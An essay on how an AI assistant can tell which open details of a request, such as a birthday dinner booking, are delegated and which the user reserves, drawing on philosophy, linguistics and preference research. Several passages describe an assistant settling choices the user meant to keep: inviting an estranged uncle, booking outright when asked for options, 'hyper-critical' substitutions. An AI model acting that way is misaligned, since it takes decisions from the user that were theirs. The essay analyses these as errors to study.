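# Which open choices in a request are the assistant's to make, and which the user means to keep

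## What kinds of open choice does a request contain?

A request almost never determines every detail of the result. A customer who asks a decorator to paint the hall white has not named the shade, the finish or the day. Somebody has to decide these things before the work is done, and the customer may be glad to leave some of them to the decorator but want to decide others personally. Requests to AI assistants, which are software systems that carry out instructions in ordinary language by searching, writing, sending messages and making bookings, also leave both kinds of choice open. A current assistant can work through a long task without stopping, so it may settle dozens of these details before the user looks at anything.

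An *open choice* is something a request leaves undetermined that somebody must settle before the task is complete. *Settling* a choice means fixing it so that the user has to act to undo it. *Leaving it open* means doing the rest of the task while the user can still choose. A choice is *delegated* if the user is content to have the assistant settle it, *reserved* if the user means to settle it personally, now or later, and *unassigned* if the user has not yet considered who should settle it. Lawyers use a related notion, the scope of an agent's authority, for the acts and decisions that a principal (the person the agent acts for) has handed over.

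A user might ask an assistant to arrange a dinner for their mother's 70th birthday, for twelve people, on a fixed date and within a budget. This request is fairly detailed, but it doesn't mention the restaurant, the wine, the shape of the table, whether to sit indoors or on the terrace, whether an estranged uncle gets one of the twelve places, or who gives the toast. More choices appear as the work proceeds, because once the restaurant is booked, there is a menu to agree on and a deposit to pay.

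### Why plans have gaps

Philosophers of action have good reasons for treating such gaps as a normal part of planning rather than as faults in the request. Bratman (1987), in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, treats intentions as elements of partial plans. On this view, a person who intends to give a dinner in June has adopted a plan with most of its parts still missing and has committed to supplying them.

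Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, applied the idea to the design of artificial agents. Their agents have limited time for reasoning and cannot foresee how the world will change, so highly detailed plans about the far future are often not worth making. Instead, an agent decides on an end and leaves the means for later. In their example, someone decides to buy a book at the bookstore but postpones deciding which route to take and whether to pay with Visa or MasterCard. Leaving details open also makes a plan easier to fit with others. Someone who plans to spend all their cash at lunch can still plan to buy the book, because they can use a card, but a plan to buy it with cash would conflict with the lunch. Similarly, if the wine for the birthday dinner is left open and the restaurant turns out to be more expensive than expected, the user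 can still choose cheaper bottles.

Bratman and colleagues require that an agent fill in a plan, "as time goes by", as far as the agent believes necessary for carrying it out. The agent can put off reasoning about a gap until the plan is in danger of failing without an answer, but no longer. Each open choice therefore has its own deadline. For the restaurant it may fall weeks before the party, for the terrace on the afternoon itself, and for the toast when the glasses are full. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) defends a norm of rationality that governs reasoning over time and requires agents to fill in the details of partial plans. A user who has not yet chosen the restaurant has made no mistake, but never choosing one would be a mistake.

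A planner who acts alone only has to decide when to fill a gap and what to fill it with. When someone else carries out part of the plan, they also have to settle who fills the gap, and the idea of a partial plan doesn't settle that. The idea does show that a missing detail is poor evidence of an oversight. A missing detail is equally poor evidence that the planner wants help, since people leave gaps in plans they intend to carry out entirely by themselves.

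### Five kinds of gap

The shape of the table is the simplest case. The user would be equally happy with a round or a long one, so they delegate the choice out of indifference. Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser gave the standard account of such indifference in their 1977 philosophy paper "Picking and Choosing". They distinguish *choosing*, where a person's preferences between the alternatives determine which one they take, from *picking*, where the preferences are symmetrical and no reason favours either side. Sunstein remarks in *Picking vs. Choosing* that people pick constantly, in grocery stores and perhaps even in the voting booth. The assistant may decide for the user when the user would only have been picking.

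*Non-Reasoned Decision-Making* (Stone, 2014) describes these situations as ones where the reasons *known to the agent* fail to single out an option. That qualification is important when two parties are involved, because one may know a reason that the other doesn't. Suppose the assistant has read that the mother is hard of hearing. That is a reason to prefer a round table, so a sensible assistant asks for one, and the user, who had not thought of this, loses nothing.

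The choice of wine is different because the user delegates it out of trust. This user cares a good deal about what the guests drink, but knows little about wine and expects the assistant to choose better. They want a good answer, whereas an indifferent user would accept any answer. *Second-Order Decisions* (Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit, 1998), a study of the strategies people use to avoid or simplify decisions, distinguishes picking from delegating by who does the thinking and when. Picking takes little thought either beforehand or at the moment of decision. Delegating also takes little thought beforehand, but it can leave a heavy burden for whoever then has to decide. An assistant that chose the table by tossing a coin would have done everything the user wanted. Choosing the wine that way would have let the user down, even if the bottle happened to be excellent, because the user was relying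 on the assistant to think about the choice.

For dinners, indifference roughly goes with low stakes and trust with high ones, but Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit give reasons not to rely on this pattern. People also pick when the stakes are enormous, if the alternatives are too different to compare or the consequences too large to face. And they sometimes delegate a decision they would have made correctly, simply to avoid the responsibility. A user might hand over even the question of the uncle so that they can tell the family somebody else drew up the list. That user isn't indifferent, but has no special faith in the assistant's judgment either. The case doesn't fit neatly under either ground for delegation, though for practical purposes it is closer to trust, because the answer makes a difference that the user will have to live with.

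The terrace is a reserved choice that the user means to make after seeing the weather forecast. *Pro-Tempore Disjunctive Intentions* (Ferrero, 2016) analyses this attitude by contrasting two people who both intend "A or B". One is offered a tray with two cookies, wants one, and does not mind which. The other is going to either a conference in Italy or a festival in Austria, which take place at the same time, and does not yet know which will be better. The traveller intends to keep both trips viable until one proves better or pursuing both becomes impossible, and then to pursue only one. If neither has proved better by the time pursuing both becomes impossible, the traveller will settle for either.

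The two attitudes call for different conduct from a helper. Nothing obliges the cookie-eater to protect both options, and if one cookie comes within reach early there is every reason to take it. The traveller is committed to keeping both trips possible, and this has a price: two sets of preparations, the expense of deciding late, and other opportunities forgone. An indifferent user who writes "terrace or indoors" has left the assistant free to take whichever table it finds first. A user who is waiting for the forecast, and writes exactly the same words, needs the assistant to hold both, perhaps for a fee. (How large a fee is worth paying depends on the odds of rain and the cost of the wrong table, and can be calculated.)

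Ferrero also claims that all partial plans share the traveller's structure and differ only in how hard it is to keep the options open and how far the consequences of the choice spread. This fits the gaps that a planner expects to fill better later, but it fits the table less well, because the user is not waiting to learn anything about its shape. An assistant that kept both possibilities open until the evening of the party would waste everyone's time.

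Waiting does not help with the uncle, because the user may already know everything relevant about the quarrel, the mother's feelings and how the uncle behaves when he drinks. The user reserves this choice because they want to make it themselves. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit observe that people often think it important to take responsibility for a decision even when another strategy would produce a better outcome. Their example is an elected official who will not hand a question to better-informed people because voters elected the official to decide it. Inviting the uncle is somewhat similar, because part of the invitation's meaning is that a family member wanted him there.

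The user can delegate the choice of seating by adding a condition, such as "terrace if the forecast at noon is dry", because the forecast was all the user was waiting for and the assistant can read it just as well. Ferrero notes that an intention like the traveller's might develop this way, into a pair of conditional plans, as the planner learns more. No comparable information would make inviting the uncle a delegated choice. A user could write "invite him if he apologises", but then the user has made the decision and the assistant is carrying it out.

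The remaining choice is who should give the toast. The user has never thought about this, or about who should decide it. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit call a decision about how to handle a decision, for example by rule, routine or delegation, a second-order decision. A user whose choice is unassigned has not made a second-order decision about it. But Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit also point out that many second-order decisions are so reflexive that they do not seem to be decisions at all. If the eldest daughter has given the toast at every family party for twenty years, the choice is already settled, even though nobody explicitly made it and the user would not think to mention it.

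Sunstein (2024), in *Second-Order Agency*, adds that many people want to choose whether and when to decide for themselves, and value that control in its own right. If so, an assistant that assigns the toast to a cousin has decided both who will give the toast and who gets to choose the speaker.

### Open and closed delegation

Computer scientists and cognitive scientists have studied the same subject from the helper's side. The fullest early account is Falcone and Castelfranchi's *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (1999). They call the two parties the client and the contractor, and they define a task as an action paired with the state of the world it brings about. In *closed* delegation, the client specifies the task completely and expects the contractor only to execute it. In *open* delegation, the client specifies a complex or abstract action,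 or just a result, and the contractor has to work out the rest. Most real requests fall somewhere in between. A request can also leave the assistant to judge whether to act at all, as when a user tells it to order a cake "if we need one".

People use open delegation to save effort or because they lack know-how. Falcone and Castelfranchi put more weight on a third reason, which is that the client often cannot specify the task fully because carrying it out requires local and up-to-date knowledge that only the contractor will have. For example, a user asking for a dinner reservation does not know which restaurants have a table for twelve that night. Falcone and Castelfranchi also argue that open delegation requires trust in the contractor's competence, and that this trust has several dimensions. A client who trusts a contractor to find a plan, but not to choose between plans, will delegate the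 search and keep the choice.

Their account touches on who decides but does not settle it. They say a contractor has *discretion* over a task when the client has delegated some decision about it. But they also measure the openness of a delegation by how little the client specified, and treat a less specified task as one that gives the contractor more autonomy. These two ideas agree only if every unspecified detail is a delegated decision, and the terrace and the uncle are unspecified details that the user did not delegate. They also write that open delegation always involves delegating at least the search for a plan and its application, and "sometimes" a decision between alternatives. An assistant can therefore search for restaurants, compare them and check their tables while the user keeps the decision. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit likewise describe a continuum from mere consultation to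 full authority over the outcome.

The same paper by Falcone and Castelfranchi classifies the ways a contractor may depart from a request in order to be helpful. Suppose the user asks the assistant to phone a particular restaurant and reserve a table for twelve.

| Level of help | What the contractor does | At the dinner |
|---|---|---|
| Literal help | Adopts exactly the delegated task | Phones and reserves the table |
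| Overhelp | Goes beyond the task without changing the client's plan | Also orders a taxi for the mother |
| Critical help | Achieves the result but changes the plan or action | Finds the line busy and reserves through the website |
| Critical overhelp | Goes beyond the task and changes the plan | Reserves through the website and orders the taxi |
| Hyper-critical help | Serves an interest the client overlooked, in place of the delegated task | Decides that the mother needs rest and books a caterer for lunch at home |

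They think this kind of initiative distinguishes a real collaborator from a mere tool, and they expect clients normally to welcome it. They give two kinds of reason why a client might object. The help may damage the client's goals, as it would if the taxi arrived just as a grandson turned up to drive the mother himself. Or the contractor may not have been *entitled* to act. They define a contractor as entitled when both parties know that the client is committed not to oppose the action or be surprised by it. They set aside this second kind of conflict because it concerns role and status, which their analysis of plans doesn't cover.

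For reserved choices, the issue is mainly whether the assistant was entitled to choose. An assistant that sends the uncle an invitation may not have overhelped. The user asked for a dinner for twelve and the assistant filled one of the places, so this is literal help if an unspecified detail counts as a delegated one. A scale of how far the contractor went beyond the task can't capture the problem, because the assistant made the reserved choice within the task.

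Recent work on AI agents still builds on this tradition. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a paper from Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue that delegation assigns authority and responsibility as well as dividing a task into parts. They list the granularity of a request (how coarse or fine its objectives are) separately from the autonomy it grants, so a request can be coarse and still grant very little autonomy. They also list subjectivity, or how far success depends on preference. Highly subjective tasks, such as designing a compelling logo, typically need a human to specify what is wanted over several rounds of feedback. Subjectivity is therefore a reasonable warning that the user may mean to keep a choice, but the two don't always go together. The wine is as much a matter of taste as anything else at the dinner, yet this user would rather not hear about it again.

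### "Book somewhere nice"

So far each choice has been an example of one kind of gap, but the same choice can be a different kind of gap for different users. Some people have strong views on seating, and some would let anyone decide about the uncle. What a choice is about therefore reveals little about which kind of gap it is. For example, five users might each write "book somewhere nice", say nothing else about the restaurant, and still leave different kinds of gap.

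One user lives on a street with several decent restaurants, would be happy with any of them, and wants the booking done. Another has just moved to the city, cares a lot that the evening goes well, and believes the assistant will find a better place than they could. A third is waiting to hear whether an aunt who uses a wheelchair can come, and sent the message to get things started, assuming there would be time to choose the restaurant after she answered. A fourth sees finding the restaurant as part of the present and expects to see suggestions before anything is final. The fifth typed the message while boarding a train and hasn't thought about whether they want a say.

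Each request leaves out the same thing, the name of a restaurant, and the best answer is also the same if one restaurant happens to suit the mother, the budget and the aunt. An assistant that books it outright does what the newcomer hoped for, but takes the choice away from the user who was looking forward to making it. The word "book" does suggest delegation, and knowing the user's habits might make delegation seem more or less likely. But the assistant would be inferring this from the wording and the person, not from the missing name.

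For the user on the train, there is not yet a fact about who should decide, so the assistant can't be right or wrong about it as it can with the other four. If the assistant asks, the user will probably form a view on the spot, and it might match the view of any of the other four.

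## What do a request's words and silences say about who decides?

Most users write more than "book somewhere nice". They add phrases like "any of the places on our street will do", "send me a few first" or "not sure about the terrace yet", and each is evidence about who should decide. English has a small set of expressions for giving a choice to someone else, which linguists have studied closely because they behave strangely in logic, and a larger, looser set for keeping one.

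### "Or" and "any"

A host who tells a guest "You may have tea or coffee" has allowed either drink and left the choice to the guest. Hans Kamp's 1973 paper "Free Choice Permission" made explaining why the guest may choose a standing problem for the logic of permission. Write P(A) for "the speaker permits A". In standard systems, P(A or B) holds if either P(A) or P(B) holds, so the guest could infer only that at least one of the drinks is allowed. The natural fix is to add a rule that P(A or B) implies both P(A) and P(B). But these systems already have a rule that P(A) implies P(A or B) for any B. With both rules, P(A) implies P(A or B), which implies P(B), so a user who let an assistant book the terrace would also have let it cancel the party.

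Commands raise a similar problem. The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross pointed out in 1941 that "Post the letter" seems to imply "Post the letter or burn it", since anyone who posts the letter has done one or the other. Yet nobody who gave the first order would accept burning the letter as obeying it.

Maria Aloni's 2007 paper "Free Choice, Modals, and Imperatives" addresses both puzzles by treating "or" as introducing a set of alternatives. "Any" does the same, with one alternative for each thing in the range. An imperative then has two conditions. At least one alternative must come true, and every alternative must be compatible with what the speaker wants. So a user who writes "Book the terrace or a table indoors" has told the assistant to book one of the two and permitted either. A plain statement of obligation has only the first condition, which is why "Book any table" sounds natural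 and "You must book any table" sounds odd.

On this analysis, an assistant given "A or B" or "any A" as an instruction may choose, but not always. In 1965 Lennart Åqvist distinguished commands that offer a choice from commands that merely present alternatives. For example, a user who writes "Get the restaurant to confirm the terrace or cancel the booking" wants the terrace and mentions cancelling only as a fallback. An assistant that cancels at once because that is quicker has misread the instruction.

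Offering two options also doesn't give permission to choose between them if the speaker says they don't know which one applies. "You may have tea or coffee, but I forget which" allows only one drink, and the guest needs to find out which. Similarly, a user who is waiting for the weather forecast and writes "terrace or indoors, I don't know which yet" hasn't left the choice to the assistant.

Semanticists disagree about where the permission comes from. Aloni places it in the meaning of the sentence. Others, building on Angelika Kratzer and Junko Shimoyama's 2002 work on German indefinites, think listeners infer it by asking why the speaker mentioned both options instead of one. If they inferred it the way they infer "not all" from "some", it should take them extra time, but Emmanuel Chemla and Lewis Bott found in four experiments published in 2014 that it doesn't. The dispute matters little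 for an assistant, because on either view "I don't know which yet" overrides the permission. The experiments do suggest that readers take such a sentence as an open offer by default, so a user who means something else has reason to add a few words.

"Any" also differs from a plain "a". Nirit Kadmon and Fred Landman argued in 1993 that "any" widens the range of things under discussion, so that the speaker gives up exceptions they might otherwise have kept in mind. A user who asks for "any restaurant" has said that nearly every restaurant is acceptable, which a request for "a restaurant" leaves unsaid. Limits set elsewhere in the request still apply, so "any restaurant" from a user who has just given a budget means any restaurant within it.

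### Not minding and not knowing

The ending "-ever" can express indifference or ignorance. A user who writes "book whichever restaurant has a table for twelve" doesn't mind which restaurant it is, so the assistant can choose. A user who writes "book whichever restaurant my sister took us to last year" has a particular restaurant in mind but can't name it, so the assistant has to find out which one it was.

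Veneeta Dayal's "Free Relatives and Ever" (1997) and Kai von Fintel's "Whatever" (2000) gave the accounts that most later work starts from. Von Fintel's example of ignorance is a remark that there is a lot of garlic in whatever Arlo is cooking, made by someone who can smell the dish but not identify it. His example of indifference is Zack, who simply voted for whoever was at the top of the ballot. The speaker may know who that was, but "whoever" adds that Zack would have voted just as readily for a different name in that spot.

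Both uses involve possible situations in which the description fits something different. With Arlo's dish, the speaker can't rule these situations out. With Zack's vote, the speaker knows they aren't real but uses them to describe Zack's attitude. The same expression can therefore have either use, and only the context shows which.

For an assistant the practical question is whether a wrong answer is possible. If it books a restaurant the sister has never visited, it has failed, however good the food is. There was no choice to make, only a fact to find. If it books any place with a table for twelve, it can't be wrong in that way. (Though a user who wrote "whichever restaurant has a table" may have assumed that only one would. If six turn out to be free, the user has not strictly said anything about how to choose among them, and indifference is a reasonable guess rather than part of the message.)

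"Whichever you think best" signals that the user trusts the assistant to choose. "Surprise me" goes further, because asking the user to choose would spoil the surprise.

A speaker can use English "any" to delegate a choice out of either indifference or trust. Someone who says "any red will do" might be happy with a bottle taken at random, or might be counting on a sommelier to do better than random. The Spanish expression *uno cualquiera* is less ambiguous. *Juan cogió una carta cualquiera* means that Juan took a card and that he took it indiscriminately. In their 2018 paper "Projecting Possibilities in the Nominal Domain", Luis Alonso-Ovalle and Paula Menéndez-Benito analyse the second part of this meaning as concerning Juan's decision, not what the speaker knows about the card.

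A user who asks in Spanish for *una botella cualquiera* is asking the assistant to choose a bottle without taking trouble over it. A user relying on the assistant's knowledge of wine would not put it that way. But the phrase can also mean something like "nothing special", so *un restaurante cualquiera* may well be a run-of-the-mill restaurant. A user who meant this would be requiring an ordinary restaurant, which would be rather strange for a 70th birthday. English "any old restaurant" has some of the same ambiguity.

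### Wordings that keep a choice

Users have no standard word for keeping a choice, as they have "any" for leaving one to the assistant. They seldom write "I reserve this decision". They usually mention a next step, and the assistant can infer from who will take it whether the user means to keep the decision.

"Send me a few options" is the clearest of the common phrases about who decides. The user expects to choose, since nothing else would explain wanting more than one option. An assistant that finds three good restaurants, books the best and sends the other two for information has followed nearly every word of the request but made the choice the user meant to make.

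A user who says "I'll check with my sister" keeps the choice by naming the person whose answer they are waiting for. "I'll" also means that the user plans to do the checking. Even if an assistant has the sister's number and could get the same answer sooner, calling her would be a mistake if the user wanted to talk to her about the party anyway, or if she expects to hear from family. The decision may also not be the user's alone, since someone who checks with a sister about inviting their uncle may be giving her a veto.

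"Not sure" can be a request for help, but adding "yet" implies that the user is still deciding and expects to finish. In seven studies, *Consumer Preference for a No-Choice Option* (Dhar, 1997) found that people put off choosing when no alternative has a decisive advantage, and that the difference in attractiveness between the options affected how often they did so. Someone who is "not sure yet" between two restaurants may therefore find them about equally good. By saying "yet", they have told the assistant that they are waiting to choose, as Dhar's shoppers did. This distinguishes them from an indifferent user, even though both may see two equally good options and an onlooker might reasonably say that it doesn't matter which one gets the booking.

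Unlike the others, "for now" lets the assistant go ahead. A user who writes "put us indoors for now" wants an indoor table booked today but is keeping the option to change it. The assistant should make a booking that can be moved and avoid one with a non-refundable deposit. If the only available table has to be paid for in full, the phrase no longer settles what the assistant should do, because that booking wouldn't be "for now" in the sense the user meant.

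These wordings share a weakness, which is that the user may not decide in time. A user who promised to check with their sister and then forgot still hasn't given the choice to the assistant, but the restaurant will give the table to somebody else on Friday.

### Suggest, shortlist, draft, arrange, book

The main verb of a request is often better evidence of who decides than anything around it, because it specifies what must exist when the work is finished. An assistant told to *suggest* a restaurant is done once the user has a proposal to look at. The assistant hasn't booked anything, and the user is free to ignore the proposal.

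The word *shortlist* leaves a little more to the assistant. If there are forty possible restaurants and the assistant returns four, the user will choose among those four and probably never look at the others, so the assistant has in effect ruled out thirty-six. A user who asks for a shortlist has agreed to filtering in general, but may not have agreed to every ground for it. The request plainly covers dropping places that can't seat twelve, but not dropping every Indian restaurant because the assistant assumes a woman of seventy won't like the food. The user couldn't tell from the list that the assistant had done this.

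The word *draft* lets the assistant fill every gap without making any choice final. In a draft invitation, it has to choose a greeting, a tone, an arrival time and perhaps a line about presents, because the user wouldn't want blanks. The user decides whether to send the draft, so they can veto anything in it. The assistant may therefore put the uncle's name on a draft guest list, where the user can strike it out, but it should never send him an invitation. This protects the user only if they read the draft carefully. If the uncle is the ninth of twelve names and the user skims, they can miss a choice they meant to make.

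A user who says *book* is asking for a finished reservation, so someone has to choose the restaurant, but the verb doesn't settle who. An assistant that found two places, asked which the user preferred and then booked that one would have done exactly what it was told. The request does suggest delegation indirectly, because a user who asks for a finished booking in one message, when they could have asked for suggestions, probably isn't expecting another round of messages. However, "book the restaurant" suggests that there is already a particular restaurant, and an assistant that doesn't know which one should find out instead of choosing.

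*Arrange* is broader but less definite. A dinner needs a place, a time, a table and food, so a user who asks an assistant to arrange one is asking it to provide for these, which involves many choices. Whether to have a toast and who the twelfth guest will be also fall under the broad heading of arranging a birthday party, but the dinner can be arranged without settling either.

The five verbs therefore can't be ranked on a single scale from less freedom to more. "Book" lets the assistant commit the user on one matter but gives it no authority over the wine. "Arrange" covers a dozen matters and leaves it unclear how far the assistant may go on each. Falcone and Castelfranchi point out that a client can delegate the search for a plan without delegating the decision. A user who says "suggest" or "shortlist" has done just that, but "arrange" mixes the search with the decision.

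### When the user says nothing

Users don't mention most of the choices they leave open. In the birthday request, the user doesn't mention wine, and it is easy to conclude that they would have if they cared.

The standard theory behind that conclusion comes from Paul Grice's lectures, published as "Logic and Conversation" (1975). Grice held that people interpret each other on the assumption that speakers are cooperating. One of his maxims, the maxim of quantity, is that speakers should give as much information as the current purposes of the exchange require, and no more. To illustrate it, he said that someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six.

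The maxim lets a listener learn from what a speaker leaves out, but an omission need not mean that the speaker is indifferent. In one of Grice's examples, someone planning a holiday with a friend wants to visit a third person on the way and asks where that person lives. The friend answers "Somewhere in the South of France", which is less than the planner needs. The friend evidently doesn't know which town it is, and would have had to make something up to say more. A user who asks for "somewhere nice" may be vague for the same reason.

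The inference from silence to delegation needs several steps, which are easier to examine when set out separately:

1. The user did not say that they wanted to make this choice.
2. A cooperative user who wanted to make it would have said so.
3. So the user does not have the wish to make it.
4. The user has a view about who should make it.
5. So the user is content for the assistant to make it.

Linguists have studied the move from 3 to 5 in other cases. Uli Sauerland's 2004 paper "Scalar Implicatures in Complex Sentences" distinguishes the weaker conclusion that a speaker does not believe something from the stronger one that the speaker believes it to be false. To reach the stronger conclusion, the listener has to assume that the speaker has an opinion on the matter. That assumption is step 4, and it fails for every unassigned choice, such as the restaurant for the user who wrote while boarding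 a train.

The argument relies even more on step 2, which holds only if the user noticed the choice, thought the assistant might make it without asking, thought now was the time to mention it, and had no reason to avoid mentioning it. Any of these conditions can fail. Nobody mentions the toast because nobody has thought of it. A user who sees finding the restaurant as part of the present expects the assistant to offer suggestions, so it doesn't occur to them to ask for any. A user may find it painful to write about the uncle, or may think it obvious that an assistant wouldn't send an invitation to a family outcast.

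The timing condition fails more often than it might seem. Under Grice's maxim, speakers need to say only what the exchange requires at its current stage, and people who plan as Bratman describes leave most of a plan blank until they need it. In the first message, the user waiting to hear from an aunt needs somebody to start looking, but doesn't need to say who will choose at the end. The user's silence on that point means "not yet", which would be entirely cooperative.

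Silence becomes better evidence that the user is leaving a choice to the assistant as the user learns more about that choice. If the restaurant has asked for the wine order by noon, the assistant has passed that on, and the user has replied about the menu and the parking but not the wine, then the user has been told about the choice and its deadline, though they may have overlooked the line. Silence is also better evidence when the user has been specific about similar things. Someone who names the grape for the white and says nothing about the red has clearly thought about wine, whereas the birthday request gives only a headcount, a date and a budget, which are little evidence of what else the user had in mind.

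It is also a common mistake to infer that users who don't say what they want don't care what they get. People often leave out a preference because they expect a sensible partner to work it out. Grice's warning against saying more than necessary encourages this. For example, someone asking for a restaurant doesn't add that it should be clean. Yun, Stacy and Gao (2025) tested how people choose ambiguous signals in a cooperative task on a grid, and their results support the idea that people reason about what would be best for the pair. If so, a terse request may come from a user who has definite wishes and trusts the assistant to infer them.

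Some users have a preference that they could not have stated. Sela and Simonson (2025), in *The feeling of preference*, describe a sense of having a preference in some domain, or of being able to form one. People can have this sense before they see any options and without any earlier preference to recall. A user in this state says nothing about which restaurant they want because they don't know yet, but they would know at once if shown three menus. Tests of language models, the systems behind current assistants, have started to distinguish an unstated preference from no preference. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) gives "the user is indifferent" and "the description does not state the user's preference" as separate answers.

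Even a user who doesn't care about the result may not want the assistant to decide. For example, a user may have no idea which cousin should give the toast and still want to ask the cousin themselves.

### "Anywhere is fine"

Since silence is such poor evidence, the obvious remedy is to ask. But a user who answers "Anywhere is fine" may not mean it. Two groups of marketing researchers have studied what people mean when they give a friend this answer, and what the friend believes they mean.

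Liu and Min (2020), in *Where Do You Want to Go for Dinner?*, divide the people planning an outing into a requestor, who asks what the other would like, and a responder, who answers. In The Conversation's *Decision-making experts explain how to avoid arguments over where to get dinner*, Liu and Min describe a study of pairs of people walking together on a university campus. They chose one person in each pair at random to text the other a dinner invitation and ask them to pick between two named restaurants. The inviters almost always said they would rather hear the name of a restaurant than hear that either was fine. Many of their friends replied that they would be fine with anything, but separately told the researchers that they did have a preference.

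The pattern recurred in further experiments on films and museums, with about 2,000 participants in all, according to the researchers' summary for INSEAD Knowledge. Requestors mostly wanted the decision to be easy, while responders mostly wanted to seem easygoing, and hence likeable. The responders misjudged the effect, since requestors were less inclined to invite them again. Korde and Langlois add, in an interview with the two researchers also titled *Where Do You Want to Go for Dinner?*, that the mismatch also appears in groups and shrinks when the requestor has a strong preference. For example, a person who badly wants sushi is pleased to hear that anywhere is fine.

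In one of the studies, responders were almost twice as likely to state their preference when the friend asking had said they disliked choosing. The responders' taste in restaurants hadn't changed, so an answer like "anywhere is fine" depends a lot on what the responder thinks the other person would like to hear.

*You Must Have a Preference* (Kim, Zwebner and colleagues, 2022) reports six studies, with more than 2,500 participants, of how people respond when someone claims to have no preference. In one, participants imagined choosing among three nearby restaurants with a friend. The friend either expressed no preference, in words such as "You decide", or leaned towards a particular restaurant. Participants whose friend expressed no preference found the decision harder and were more likely to think the friend was hiding a preference. In other studies, people chose snacks or games to share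 with a partner. When the partner claimed not to mind, participants assumed the partner's tastes differed from their own and chose options they themselves liked less. The partners did not expect any of these reactions.

How close the friends were made no difference, Lanzrath and Holz report in *Why Declaring Your Dinner Choice Matters*, based on an interview with the researchers. The researchers attribute this to everyday tastes shifting with hunger, tiredness and mood, so that even a partner of many years can't be sure what the other wants tonight. The effects were stronger among people whose own preferences were weak.

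Kim and colleagues also found that listeners liked a friend less for claiming not to mind. Alix Barasch, one of the researchers, calls this "a tiny difference on the margin" in CU Boulder's *Should we see 'Barbie' or 'Oppenheimer?'* (2023). Barasch attributes it to disbelief, and says that if the indifference seems genuine, the decision is still harder but the listener likes the friend no less. For the earlier studies, *When Someone Asks Your Opinion, Give It* (Barasch, Woolley and Liu, 2023) attributes the drop in liking more to the unpleasantness of having to decide. Both may contribute, but disbelief is more interesting for the question of who decides.

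Together, the studies show that listeners are often right to suspect that a friend who says "anywhere is fine" has an unstated preference. But those words don't indicate what the preference is, and listeners in the experiments guessed anyway, assuming that a friend who hides a preference must want the opposite of what the listener wants. INSEAD Knowledge describes the result as a choice that no one preferred; if the listeners had taken their friends at their word, they could at least have chosen what they liked themselves.

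A partial answer helps more than a statement of no preference. In *I'd Like Anything But Anchovies*, Wang and Donnelly (2024) ran six preregistered studies with 3,601 participants, comparing "I have no preference, but it's your call" with replies that ruled something out, such as "anything but country music". Ruling out an unpopular option made the decision easier, because the person choosing inferred that their tastes were alike. The differences were modest, and the charted average difficulty ratings all lie between 2.15 and 3.11 on a scale from 1 to 7, so even the hardest condition wasn't very hard. Still, "anything but seafood" is a good answer to get from a user. It is more believable than "anything" as a sign that the user is leaving the rest of the choice to the assistant, since they have evidently thought about it.

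### From friends to assistants

These exchanges are most like the case where the assistant asks a question and the user answers it. The assistant is then in the requestor's position and has to judge how far to trust "anywhere is fine". A user's first message is not much like any of them, since nobody has yet asked the user for a preference.

An assistant can probably trust "anywhere is fine" more than a friend could. The responders in Liu and Min's studies were protecting a friendship, and a user has little to gain by seeming easygoing to software. That motive may not disappear entirely. In experiments published in 1999, Clifford Nass, Youngme Moon and Paul Carney found that people rated a computer more kindly when that same computer asked for the ratings than when they gave them elsewhere. Those ratings were of the computer's performance, though, and people's habits with machines may have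 changed since. A more ordinary reason for saying "anywhere is fine" to an assistant is that the user is busy. They don't want to think about restaurants at the moment, but may still have opinions when they sit down to eat.

The listener's position is also different. A friend who hears "you decide" has their own tastes and will share the meal, so they compare the two sets of tastes and fear a clash. An assistant won't be eating, and it has no favourite of its own to give up and no reason to suppose that the user secretly wants the opposite. If it second-guessed a plain statement of indifference, it would repeat the error that Kim and colleagues found, without the friend's reason for making it.

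However, the user is also choosing for the other people at the dinner. George Mason University's *Why choosing stuff to share is an ordeal* (2026) reports research in which people choosing something to share became anxious, mainly because they didn't know what the others liked. They made safer choices, such as wines labelled as the most popular. A user with eleven guests to please may say "anywhere is fine" to escape this worry. But they are speaking only for themselves, so the assistant still doesn't know whether anywhere would suit their mother, for example.

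The studies measured whether people had a preference about the outcome, but none asked who they thought should decide. If a user who would quietly prefer Thai food says "your call" and the assistant books an Italian restaurant, the user may be disappointed, but they can't complain that the assistant took a decision that was theirs, because they explicitly gave it away. "Your call" is strong evidence of delegation even when it is a poor guide to taste. The studies do undermine the assumption that the user delegated out of indifference. An assistant told "anywhere is fine" should go ahead and choose, and should choose as carefully as if the user had a preference, since they quite possibly do.

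The evidence covers only minor decisions, and Liu and Min write that they don't know whether people behave the same way when choosing a holiday or a house. The uncle's invitation is free and takes a minute to send, but inviting him is a bigger decision than choosing a film. "Whatever you think" therefore deserves more doubt as an answer about him than as an answer about the table.

The table grades the cues on the strength of the semantics and the studies. The grades are judgments, not measured frequencies, and they apply to one cue at a time. (Several cues together can be weighed numerically.)

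| Cue | Direction | Strength | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Any restaurant", "either is fine", unprompted | Delegated, usually from indifference | Strong | A limit set elsewhere in the request, such as the budget |
| "Whichever you think best", "surprise me" | Delegated from trust | Very strong | A choice the user could not have had in mind, such as inviting the uncle |
| "Whichever restaurant…" with a description | Delegated if several places fit | Moderate | The user means one particular place and can't name it |
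| "A or B" in an instruction | Delegated | Moderate to strong | "I don't know which yet", or B is only a fallback |
| *Una botella cualquiera* | Delegated from indifference | Strong | The user means "an ordinary bottle" |
| "Anywhere is fine", in answer to a question | Delegated, though the user may well have a preference | Strong on who decides, weak on indifference | The stakes are high, or other people's wishes matter more than the user's |
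| "Anything but seafood" | Delegated, apart from what the user ruled out | Strong | The user was ruling out the worst option before choosing personally |
| "Book" | Delegated, for what the booking requires | Moderate | "Book the restaurant", when the user has already chosen one |
| "Arrange" | Delegated, for what the event can't do without | Moderate for the table, weak for the toast | The choice is about people and not logistics |
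| "Draft" | The assistant fills the gaps and the user keeps the sending | Strong | The user has said to send it when it is ready |
| "Suggest", "shortlist", "send me a few options" | Reserved | Strong | "…and book the best one" |
| "For now" | The assistant may go ahead and the user keeps the revision | Strong | The only available booking can't be changed |
| "Not sure yet" | Reserved | Strong | The user goes on to ask what the assistant would do |
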